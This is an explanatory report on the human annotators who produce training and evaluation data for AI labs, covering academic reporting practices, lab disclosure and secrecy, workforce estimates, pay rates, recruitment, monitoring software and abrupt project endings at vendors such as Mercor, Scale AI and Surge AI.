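It may be unfair to expect labs to describe their annotators in detail if academic researchers don't either. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, report annotation work. They searched papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one of its journals for terms such as "human evaluation". Their final sample was 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks.

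That was too many to read by hand, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details. To test it, the researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers themselves and settled their disagreements by discussion. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like Fleiss' kappa. The model scored 0.606 against the settled answers. Pairs of human coders scored 0.585 with each other before discussion, so even trained researchers often disagreed about what a paper had reported. The model was therefore about as reliable as a careful person, but only moderately reliable, and the broad patterns are more trustworthy than the coding of any single paper.

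Papers often reported how researchers recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they annotated, but often omitted their training, language proficiency, pay and demographic background, how researchers resolved disagreements and how far annotators agreed. These omissions were especially common in studies where people judged a model's output, which are the closest to human feedback work. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. Academics often leave out pay too, even though they usually have no trade secrets to protect.

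Kunilovskaya and colleagues also proposed a score for each task, which is the number of details reported divided by the number that apply. They treat ten details as applicable to every task:

- the guidelines;
- how researchers recruited the annotators;
- the annotators' training, expertise, language proficiency and education;
- the number of annotators and the number of items they annotated;
- pay;
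- any filtering of the results afterwards.

Anthropic's two sentences cover one of the ten details, recruitment, because they mention data work platforms. On a generous reading, they also cover pay, because they include the words "fair and ethical". By the same count, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper covers at least six: guidelines, recruitment, training, education, the number of annotators and the number of items. A system card summarises many projects, so it can't describe each in as much detail as a research paper can. But several of the ten details, such as the number of annotators, would take only a few words to add.

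### Would disclosure help competitors?

Anthropic told the FMTI that further details about its human-made data are proprietary, and that it withholds them "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave almost the same answer about the amount of its training data, the languages in that data and the companies that license data to Anthropic. OpenAI gave no reason for the human data items it left blank. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for some of these details and weak for others.

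**Instructions.** Labs have the strongest case for secrecy about the instructions they give workers. Long instructions that cover many corner cases, like rubrics, record what a lab has learned about good answers, often at great expense, and a competitor could give them to its own vendors immediately. Still, labs do publish some of this material. Anthropic has released the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and OpenAI has released the rubrics for its medical benchmark. A lab could also publish instructions it no longer uses, or the passages about workers, such as when they may skip an upsetting task.

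A breakdown of annotators by subject could show competitors where a lab is investing, for example if it suddenly hired 500 chemists. A rounded total would reveal much less. Anthropic evidently finds it acceptable to publish some information of this kind, since it released a workforce figure in August 2026.

The case for keeping vendors' names secret is mixed. A competitor that learned which vendor supplied a lab's best data could try to buy up the vendor's time or hire the same experts. But labs already share vendors, so competitors can learn a good deal by being customers. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, found that Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work, including Scale AI, Appen and Toloka. Appen worked for every large technology company in the study except Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*.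 Vendors also sometimes name their clients. Surge AI's *Large Language Models*, a marketing page, describes how Anthropic tried several labelling platforms, found them lacking and began using Surge for RLHF. Since that page is public, Anthropic can hardly be relying on secrecy about Surge, though it may use other vendors that nobody has named publicly.

Knowing that a third of a lab's annotators live in Kenya or the Philippines would probably not help a competitor build a better model. A full list of countries might hint at which languages the lab was working on, but the FMTI criterion covers only countries with at least a quarter of the workers, so it would not reveal a small team hired for a new language.

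**Pay.** Exact rates for scarce experts have commercial value, because a competitor could use them to outbid the lab and a vendor could use them to bargain for more. But a lab could announce a pay floor, such as $15 an hour for everyone working on its models, without revealing what it paid its best mathematicians. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues published what Anthropic paid red-teamers on two marketplaces, including the price of a set of five conversations. Competitors can also ask annotators what they earn.

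**Protections.** Companies have almost no reason to keep their rules for protecting workers secret, and some already publish them. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies. Its *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes policies for DeepMind research teams that buy this kind of work. The teams may not reject large batches of tasks without a reason, and they must pay for workers' time unless there is clear evidence of fraud. They may also use vendors only in regions where workers receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers. These commitments are useful and specific, but they apply to research teams, so they may not cover all the work behind a commercial model such as Gemini.

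Google also publishes wellness standards for suppliers that provide content moderators. They cover reviewing graphic, violent, sexual or "egregious" material for Google's products, so they might apply to an annotator who reads violent chatbot answers but not to one who grades travel advice. Google calls the standards "minimum expectations only". Nobody appears to think that publishing them has helped Google's competitors.

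Competition may therefore justify silence about current instructions and detailed staffing, but it doesn't explain why labs withhold minimum pay, workers' main countries and worker protections. Labs may not have this information, because vendors set the pay and manage the workers, but that would be surprising for a lab that requires vendors to answer its questions. Or labs may expect trouble, since a company that publishes low wages can expect criticism, and workers who see what others earn may ask for more. Tech Policy Press reports that Google ended its contract with Appen after US workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour, though the timing doesn't prove that the demand was the cause.

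The simplest explanation is that too few customers ask for disclosure. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers may want to know where a model's data came from before they build on it, while chatbot users seldom do. Four companies are a small group, and IBM does not compete at the frontier, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI could be equally open without a downside. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big labs want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reward for a high one.

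A lab that wanted to publish these facts could probably get them. Vendors depend heavily on their biggest customers, as SOMO also found, so a lab could make reporting on wages and locations a condition of the next contract.

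## How many people do the work

The firmest headcount for any frontier lab comes from Anthropic. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to its platforms for collecting human feedback, and they produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August document about the catastrophic harm its models might cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) publicized them. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), traces them to section 4.5.8.2.2 of the 186-page report.

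Anthropic's figure covers everyone who could use a set of platforms over eleven months. It is more than a thousand times the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI counted for InstructGPT, but those contractors were the team for a single project.

### Access, averages and hours

The Next Web writes that these people "had that access", which would include someone who had one conversation with Claude and never came back, and might include someone who never started. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. They could therefore do the kind of work that Bai and colleagues described in 2022, but that doesn't show how many did it regularly.

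The 133 million exchanges average 2,660 for each of the 50,000 people, or roughly 400,000 a day in total over about 335 days. At that rate, the platforms handled as many exchanges in ten hours as there were comparisons in Bai and colleagues' whole dataset. The two counts are only loosely comparable, because an exchange need not involve a comparison, but they give some idea of how much the work has grown.

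Probably very few of the 50,000 workers produced close to the average of 2,660 exchanges. If the work was divided as it was in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, where about 15% of the workers made 80% of the attacks, around 7,700 people would have produced about 13,800 exchanges each, and the other 42,300 about 630 each. Over 240 working days, that is about 58 a day for each person in the busier group and fewer than three for each of the others. That project was small and recruited on open marketplaces, so it may be a poor guide to a much larger workforce hired through vendors. But a small share of the workers could easily have done most of the work, and the published figures would be the same.

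Turnover matters as well. The number of people at work at any one time is roughly:

50,000 × (average stay in months) / 11

If people stayed for three months on average, about 13,600 were working at once; if they stayed for one month, about 4,500 were. Anthropic's figures don't show which is closer, but short stays are common in this industry. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's first project for the vendor Mercor paused two days after she started and ended within about another week. Mercor workers also said that managers replaced people who couldn't meet rising demands with new recruits, which raises the cumulative count but not the number working at once.

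A rough estimate of the hours worked depends on how long each exchange takes. Red-teamers in the 2022 project could finish a conversation, which might contain several exchanges, in six minutes or less, so one to three minutes per exchange seems a reasonable guess. At three minutes each, 133 million exchanges take 6.65 million hours. A person working 40 hours a week for eleven months works about 1,900 hours, so the total is equivalent to about 3,500 full-time jobs. At one minute per exchange, it is equivalent to about 1,200.

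Even at three minutes an exchange, the average person would have spent only 133 hours in eleven months, or less than three hours a week. This estimate leaves out work that doesn't involve talking to the model. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a rubric may produce no exchanges. If Anthropic bought a lot of rubrics, its full-time equivalent could be several times higher, and the people who wrote them may not be among the 50,000.

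### Why Anthropic published the number

The number became public because of a safety lapse. Anthropic disclosed that some safeguards against helping people make biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the people using them. Anthropic used a model to screen every message people had sent in the period, and staff then read the conversations that still needed checking. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but thought its discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

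In that context, the headcount measured exposure, and readers needed it to judge how serious the lapse was. Anthropic left the number out of the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published the following month.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, before the lapse came to light, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to a passage The Next Web quotes. Anthropic has since revised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low. So for most of a year, tens of thousands of people had access to Claude through these platforms while the company left them out of both its description of how it made the model and its assessment of the risks.

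The disclosure also shows that Anthropic could count its vendors' annotators, at least roughly, and could go back and screen every message they had sent. It evidently holds a detailed record of their work, although it had left vendors to check who they were. This weakens one possible excuse for not publishing a headcount, which is that a lab can't count annotators who work for its vendors. A company that has already counted them for a security review could include the number in a system card.

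Anthropic deserves some credit. Mowshowitz points out that the report contains a good deal, some of it alarming, that the company "did not have to disclose". The figure is also more believable because a bigger number made the lapse look worse, so Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate, unlike a vendor trying to impress customers. But nobody outside the company has checked it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can call for an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one.

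It is also unclear whether all 50,000 were contractors, because Anthropic's own teams used the same infrastructure. Those teams produced 757 of the 1,197 conversations that the screening flagged for a closer look. They may still be a tiny fraction of the people on these systems, since staff whose job is to test dangerous topics would set off the screening far more often than someone grading travel advice.

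### What vendors claim

Vendors publish bigger numbers with less explanation. Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI has claimed more than 700,000 "master's, PhDs and college graduates". Both claims appear in an October 2026 article on 凤凰网, which translates an English article that was circulating by March, so the figures date from early 2026 at the latest.

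Mercor's claim is more useful because it includes a period of time. A person has to do some work in a given week to count, although one short task might be enough. On Katya's second project, there was often too little work for everyone who wanted it. Managers would announce that new tasks were half an hour away, and everyone in the Slack channel would rush to claim them before they ran out. Someone who got one task that week might be counted the same as someone who got twenty.

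Scale doesn't say what period its figure of 700,000 covers, so it could include everyone who ever signed up and uploaded a degree certificate. Most of the 700,000 were very probably not working regularly. If they had all worked ten hours a week at $20 an hour, Scale would have had to pay them about $7.3 billion a year. Mercor, one of the biggest vendors, pays its contractors about $800 million a year, based on its 2026 figures. Scale also lost orders when Meta bought into it.

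When jobs are scarce, a vendor can quickly and cheaply build a huge register of candidates without having any more work for them to do. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%. That year it began steering its users towards work on AI training data. A large register has commercial value even if there isn't work for everyone on it, because a lab that suddenly needs wildlife scientists or police chiefs can get them from a vendor that already has some on file.

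Surge AI advertises the quality of its workers. According to 凤凰网, its experts include lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records. These examples show the kinds of people Surge can reach, but not how many work for it.

The closest thing to a count for OpenAI comes from 凤凰网, which credits ChatGPT's fluency to "thousands" of workers at firms such as Scale and Surge. That is plausible, given how much the operation grew after InstructGPT, but the article gives no year or ChatGPT version for the number.

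Workers can't easily count each other either. Mercor organised some of them into teams that simulated an office, with email accounts and a hundred or more invented documents. One team's name was the equivalent of "Management Consulting World No. 133", so its members guessed that hundreds or thousands of people might be on the project. If the numbering started at one and skipped nothing, and each team had five members, there would have been at least 665 people. Those assumptions could be wrong, but a worker probably couldn't make a much better estimate.

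### From people to full-time jobs

Contractors' pay gives a better idea of how much work they do. 茄子 puts Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 at about 4.16 billion yuan, or roughly $600 million. Two-thirds of that, about $400 million, went to contractors. Over 26 weeks, that is about $15.4 million a week, or a little over $500 a week for each of 30,000 people.

How many hours that buys depends on the average rate of pay. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriting work from $45 an hour. Mercor also hires lawyers and bankers, who earn more, so it makes sense to try a higher rate too:

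| Assumed average pay | Hours paid per week | Hours per person per week | Equivalent 40-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 an hour | 342,000 | 11.4 | 8,500 |
| $90 an hour | 171,000 | 5.7 | 4,300 |

On these assumptions, Mercor's 30,000 people do the work of 4,300 to 8,500 full-time employees. The estimate would be higher if many of them earned less than $45 an hour. It is based on total pay and the hourly rate, so it does not depend on how many people shared the money. Only the hours per person would change if the number of active workers did not stay at 30,000 throughout the half-year.

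Work that averages six to eleven hours a week can still be irregular, which matters to anyone relying on it to pay rent. Workers told 凤凰网 that they had bursts of intense work between long gaps. One group spent 16 hours a day for several days producing documents for an imaginary company. Chris, a television writer who had lost work to ChatGPT, had a rush of deadlines at Mercor and then heard nothing for months.

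Pay also understates the time people work. Chris was afraid of losing his place on a project for being slow, so he turned off the time-tracking software while he read the instructions. When a task took longer than the time allowed, he turned the software off and finished the task unpaid. If other workers did the same, Mercor's contractors worked more hours than the table shows and earned less per hour.

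### Spending, and what a company filing can reveal

AI labs have together paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in their fields, according to 凤凰网. If two-thirds of that money reaches the workers, as at Mercor, and they earn $45 an hour, each billion dollars buys about 14.8 million hours of work, or around 7,400 people working full-time for a year. At $90 an hour, it buys half as many. "Billions" could mean two or nine, which is too wide a range for a useful estimate of the total workforce.

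A lab's own accounts would be a better source, and Anthropic has begun the process of making its accounts public. On October 26, 2026, it registered to sell shares to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US securities rules require a company that does this to publish its financial results and, where it matters to the business, the number of people it employs.

The rules require much less disclosure about annotators. Those who work for a vendor are not Anthropic's employees, so Anthropic could meet the headcount requirement in full without counting them. The rules also don't require a separate line for spending on human data. A company can include its vendor payments in a much larger total for research and development, unless they affect its results enough that management has to discuss them.

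The headcount in a lab's filings depends on whether it employs its annotators directly or through a vendor. xAI hired many of its tutors directly, and the hundreds it laid off in 2025 were on its own payroll. Google's raters at GlobalLogic, an outside contractor, could do very similar work without being counted as Google employees. If a lab moved a thousand annotators from its own staff to a vendor, its reported headcount would fall by a thousand, even though the same people might still be grading the same model.

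### Why the counts cannot be added

| Count | Kind of count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 people, InstructGPT | Contractors on one project, described as full-time | Paper published in 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| "Thousands", ChatGPT | Not defined | Not given | 凤凰网 |
| About 50,000 people, Anthropic | Had access, not necessarily active | May 2025 to April 2026 | The Next Web |
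| 1,200 to 3,500 jobs, Anthropic | Full-time equivalent, estimated at one to three minutes per exchange | May 2025 to April 2026 | Calculated from The Next Web's figures |
| About 30,000 people, Mercor | Active in a week, by the company's own account | By early 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| 4,300 to 8,500 jobs, Mercor | Full-time equivalent, estimated at $45 to $90 an hour | First half of 2026 | Calculated from 茄子's figures |
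| More than 700,000 people, Scale AI | Probably registered; the company gives no period | By early 2026 | 凤凰网 |

Adding Anthropic's 50,000, Mercor's 30,000 and Scale's 700,000 to get a workforce of 780,000 could count the same person three times. Someone might sign up with Scale in 2024, find no work there, move to Mercor and spend a month on a project for Anthropic, which has been one of Mercor's clients. Firms also hire through each other, as Scale did through Mercor, and both could reasonably have counted the same engineers.

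The three groups together would contain 700,000 different people if everyone in the two smaller groups had also registered with Scale, and 780,000 if nobody had. The range is narrow only because Scale's figure makes up about 90% of the total, and that figure has the least evidence that the people counted were working.

Leaving Scale out doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's count covers eleven months, while Mercor's covers a week. At least 30,000 people must have worked for Mercor over eleven months, and probably far more, given the high turnover. An unknown share of them worked on Claude. Others worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they should be counted in a total for the industry but not in one for Anthropic.

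The full-time equivalents can't be added together either, because both estimates would include any hours that Mercor's contractors spent talking to Claude. Both estimates also depend on guesses, one about the length of an exchange and the other about the average rate of pay.

Hours worked would still be the best figure for labs and vendors to publish. A worker can be registered with three firms at once, but an hour spent grading answers usually belongs to one project and one client, so a lab could add up the hours from all its vendors without counting any work twice. A vendor that pays by the hour should be able to collect them easily. Mercor already uses software that times its contractors to the second, though its records would miss the hours that people like Chris worked with the clock turned off.

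## How annotators are recruited, tested and managed

Katya, a content marketer who went to work for Mercor, is the best-documented example of an annotator's path from job advertisement to the end of a project. The Chinese article about her on 凤凰网 is a translation of Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers and people who had managed projects at data companies. Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with a grievance have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence of how the process works than of how often it goes badly.

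### Getting hired

The recruiter's LinkedIn post led Katya to a Mercor page with instructions to turn on her camera and talk to an AI called Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply, looked up the company and did the interview. Melvin, a male voice with no face, asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks after that, Mercor emailed her a job offer. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

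A physician who applied for a medical role had a similar experience, and in Mozibox Research's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor’s Medical Role* (2025) calls the AI interviewer adaptive and "surprisingly human", if a bit abrupt. The human recruiter was less helpful and couldn't answer a request for clarification.

An AI interview costs a vendor very little, so it can interview far more people than it has work for. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and some people promoted the company so aggressively that several Reddit forums banned mentions of it. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual.

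Vendors also approach people directly. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, science journalist Horgan (2026) reproduces a November email from "someone (or something) called Aditya". It invited Horgan to join Mercor's network of "Generalist Experts", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning.

None of these accounts explains how Mercor scores its interviews, so it is hard to know what the interviews select for. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT compared candidates' labels with the researchers' own. Scale's platform Remotasks used a cruder version of that idea when Dzieza signed up while reporting *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023). Anyone could join, but each type of task had an unpaid course and a test. Dzieza's test was on labelling clothes in photographs. A magazine photo of women in dresses counted as real clothing, and so did a woman's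 blouse and shorts reflected in a mirror. By the time Dzieza reached the paid work, the instructions had grown to 43 pages. This image-labelling test rewarded people for applying the client's rules even where the rules went against common sense, whereas vendors now advertise for people who will be paid for their own judgement.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

In 2023, a typical chatbot job in the United States required little beyond good English. Anna, a Texan in Dzieza's earlier article, passed an introductory exam and joined a Slack room of 1,500 people. She talked all day to a chatbot code-named Dolphin for about $14 an hour plus bonuses, and later discovered that it was Google DeepMind's Sparrow.

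Labs needed annotators with more expertise once they began ordering rubrics as well as comparisons. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays reports that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers and music students from Juilliard. Journalists were also in demand because, as the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out, editors judge whether a text is clear and accurate. Advertisements have also asked for chefs, police sergeants, private investigators and experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor".

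The shift towards expert annotators is real but partial. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts experts at only 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work and research studies. Mercor was still recruiting generalists in November 2026, and a year earlier it had about 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos for Meta.

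Specialists can also become unnecessary. One worker with a master's degree in linguistics spent a year writing rubrics for questions that the client's model couldn't answer. Late in 2025, the model began finding the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The linguist's output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended. Five months later, the linguist had found no other work.

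### What the work pays

Advertised rates vary widely. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found Mercor listings from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Surge AI had offered up to $1,000 for startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg article from November 2025. Workers' accounts are a better source for ordinary rates. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an engineer at an AI company who writes as circe describes the experience of a friend, R, who wrote maths problems for Outlier, another of Scale's platforms. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) gives a contractor's figure for pay on an OpenAI project.

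| Work | Dollars an hour | Vendor and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup chief executives, venture capital partners | Up to 1,000 | Surge AI, November 2025 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | Advertised October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Advertised October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Finance experts | Up to 150 | Mercor, January 2026 | Fortune |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | Advertised October 2026 | PYMNTS |
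| Writing realistic job tasks | At least 50 | Handshake AI, spring 2026 | Business Insider |
| Writing maths problems; reviewing other people's | 50; 25 | Outlier, by 2026 | circe |
| Tagging Instagram videos | 21, then 16 | Mercor, November 2025 | *You Could Be Next* |
| Bilingual experts | From 10 | Mercor, January 2026 | Fortune |
| Mixed annotation, United States | 10 to 25 | Remotasks, 2023 | Dzieza |
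| Mixed annotation, Kenya | 1 to 3 | Remotasks, early 2023 | Dzieza |

The top half of the table comes from advertisements, which show what vendors offer workers who are hard to find, not what most people receive. Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 an hour in January, but earnings also depend on how many hours of work are available. By August, the company said it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work a day at $86. Some people earn far more. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

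Actual pay can also differ from the advertised rate within a single project. R's project was advertised at $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour. If R spent equal time writing and reviewing, the average was $37.50 an hour. R also earned nothing for problems that the model solved quickly, because the platform considered them too easy. If one writing hour in five went unpaid for this reason, the average drops to $32.50, before counting two hours of unpaid onboarding.

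Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed had seen demands rise, time limits shrink and pay drop as a project went on. On the Instagram job, Mercor had told workers that the project would run to the end of 2025. In early November, it told them the project was ending because of "scope changes" and removed thousands of them from Slack. They soon received an email inviting them to a project called Nova, which was the same job at $16 an hour instead of $21.

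The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote in Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Minimum wage laws generally protect employees but not independent contractors, so the legality of this arrangement depends on whether these workers were employees. Several lawsuits against vendors depend on the same question.

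Evidence on pay by country is older and more limited. In 2023, Americans on Remotasks were earning at least three times as much as Kenyans, who had earned $5 to $10 an hour when the platform first arrived but whose pay had since fallen. One Kenyan annotator, Victor, earned about $3 an hour for work that probably helped train ChatGPT, since his instructions were nearly identical to OpenAI's. These figures can't be used to estimate Kenyan pay today, because Remotasks abruptly dropped thousands of workers there in March 2024. Circe reports that some of Scale's work in the Philippines eventually paid less than the local minimum wage, but gives no figures.

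A Scale spokesperson told Dzieza in 2023 that the company's economists consider the skills a project needs and the regional cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". Former employees said pay also depended on how many annotators were available and how urgently the client needed the data. Both accounts could be true, but the second better explains why Kenyan pay fell so far.

### Project Stagecraft

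The most detailed recent evidence of what a lab asks annotators to produce comes from Project Stagecraft, which Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. Handshake AI is the data arm of the job site Handshake. Business Insider obtained dozens of pages of project documents, including step-by-step instructions and a 439-row spreadsheet of occupations, from commercial pilots and pharmacists to sculptors and soil scientists. Some of the titles, such as "Geoscientists, except Hydrologists and Geographers", match the US government's standard classification of occupations, so OpenAI may have been working through the economy systematically instead of picking a few lucrative professions.

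A contractor on Stagecraft invents a persona from their own field, such as a nurse practitioner, and gives it a context, goals, reference material and a deliverable, which might be a 10-page review of the medical literature on a disease. The contractor then writes the request as if to a colleague. In one sample, the persona works for a theatre that hires local musicians for touring Broadway shows. The model has to read an extract from the musicians' union agreement and build an Excel spreadsheet for submitting the weekly payroll.

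Every step has to be possible on a computer, because the guide limits the project to "knowledge work, not manual labor". A rancher, for example, might ask for a feed budget but not for help with a difficult calving. The guide also tells contractors not to change the level of detail to suit what they think an AI "needs". Presumably OpenAI wants to know how its models handle the requests people really make at work, including the usual gaps.

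Handshake reviews each task twice, and one of the reviewers is an expert in the occupation. OpenAI does a third review, so its staff see the work, as Meta's researchers did for SAM 3, even though Handshake recruits and pays the people who do it.

The documents are strong evidence of what the instructions were, but the pay of at least $50 an hour and the total of 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers both come from one contractor, who might not have seen the whole project. It is unclear how much of the material trains ChatGPT and how much tests it, because the guide describes the purpose as mapping economically relevant tasks and evaluating the model. OpenAI and Handshake did not respond to Business Insider's questions.

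OpenAI and Handshake have also asked contractors for real work from past jobs. They wanted both the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and the finished spreadsheet, presentation or code, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which summarises a WIRED report. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information first. Each contractor therefore has to decide what a former employer would consider confidential, and would probably take the blame for a mistake.

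### Review and monitoring

Stagecraft's three reviews are part of a wider division of labour. Some annotators write rubrics and others grade them. Others use a finished rubric to write the ideal answer, or write out every step of the reasoning behind it as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself. Each person sees one stage. Ernest, a former online tutor, marked the start and end of speech in audio clips to the millisecond. In many of the clips, someone said "huh" or "I see" to a chatbot, so he guessed that he was helping it converse more naturally.

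Mercor monitors the work with a program called Insightful, which recorded everything that Chris, the television writer, did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. If Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Typing is a poor measure here, since someone may need a long time to think of a question that a frontier model will get wrong. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes complaints about surveillance at Mercor beyond those of Dzieza's interviewees.

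Data companies told Dzieza that they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. AI use is a serious concern because labs are paying for human expertise, and a model trained on too much AI-generated text can get worse. In September 2026, several contractors on OpenAI projects reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) cites internal documents on how the agencies, which manage more than 10,000 contractors, audit them for AI use.

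But vendors also create some of the temptation to use chatbots. A retail expert at Mercor had to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, which cuts the pay for each task by 56% if the hourly rate stays the same. She turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word a prompt they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound human. The client was paying for her knowledge of where models fail, but the work it received was based partly on chatbots' suggestions.

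### Why projects stop without warning

Katya's first project for Mercor ended within days, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor offered her another at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. Her third project was almost the same as the first, but it paid $8 an hour less, and she had to make the model fail as well as write the rubric in the same amount of time.

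People across the industry gave Dzieza the same explanation for these stops and starts. Suppose a lab finds its model weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor. The vendor recruits chemists to produce a batch, then the project pauses while the lab trains on it and looks at the results. If the lab then asks for slightly different data that takes longer to make, the vendor's original price no longer covers the cost, so the vendor cuts pay or sets tighter deadlines. The lab may instead want only organic chemists, have enough data, or prefer another vendor.

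A senior employee at one large data company said that labs tell vendors little about their plans, so vendors can't tell workers much either. When a purchase falls through, the vendor may have trained a thousand people for work that never arrives. The uncertainty therefore seems less likely to come from one young company's callousness, especially since workers described the same thing on Remotasks in 2023. But the labs' secrecy doesn't explain why workers bear nearly all of the cost. A vendor could pay them a small retainer between batches, but it has little reason to because independent contractors cost nothing while they wait.

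Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that this is "project based contract work", which can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change. Hagberg attributed many complaints to people who had expected a full-time job. This explanation has some merit, since an evening's work at $50 an hour may suit someone who already has a salary. It is less convincing for people who had heard that a project would run to the end of the year, or who had to respond within minutes to get any work.

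Sometimes only one worker loses access. On Surge's platform, people log in to find no tasks on their dashboard and no explanation, which they call "the dash of death". Outlier told R that it could not give details of the violation that had led it to close R's account. Some contractors on Handshake's OpenAI projects said Handshake had accused them of breaking its rules and refused to pay them up to several thousand dollars each for finished work. Handshake's support staff told one of them that "there is no appeal process". A representative declined to discuss the pay complaints with Business Insider.

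### What annotators are not told

Managers refer to "the client" and give each project a code name, such as Raven, Green Eggs and Ham, or Cabbage Patch. Workers are so afraid of breaching confidentiality that they make up substitutes for the code names, and might call Raven "Poe" on a public forum. Annotators who work out the client's identity are not allowed to tell anyone, even a colleague on the same project. One Mercor agreement limits workers to broad descriptions such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab".

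Some of this secrecy has a reason, since competitors could use a lab's instructions and thousands of workers could easily leak them. Scale told Dzieza that it gave Remotasks a different name to protect clients' confidentiality. But the restrictions cover much more than the instructions, and they affect the workers who sign them in several ways.

Secrecy about the work affects annotators' pay and careers. R couldn't list the Outlier work on a résumé. Annotators who have spent a year on a lab's hardest problems can't prove it to the next vendor, so they start again at the bottom. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power".

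Annotators also have difficulty talking to each other. Outlier forbids it on its platform, according to circe, and Mercor's representatives deleted complaints from the Reddit forum they moderate. By the time Nova opened, Mercor had removed the support channels and direct messages from its Slack. Still, Victor and other Kenyan annotators swapped tips in WhatsApp groups, and Mercor's workers set up two forums of their own.

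Secrecy also makes labs' promises hard to check. Anthropic says that it uses only platforms that believe in fair and ethical pay. Someone who earned $16 an hour from a vendor for work on Claude could dispute that, but probably wouldn't know the work was for Claude, and could lose the job for saying so. Annotators who see something worrying in a model's answers may likewise not know which company to warn. Most public complaints therefore name only the vendor, and the lab doesn't have to respond. Journalists can sometimes link a vendor's project to a lab through a leaked document, as Business Insider did with Stagecraft.

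### How labs divide work among vendors

Labs spread their orders across vendors and make them compete. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* attributes most of the spending to eight labs and large cloud companies. Labs can switch vendors easily because they have already defined the task, the quality standard and the pay rate, according to Sacra's *Handshake's move to own labeling infrastructure*, so a new vendor mostly has to find the people.

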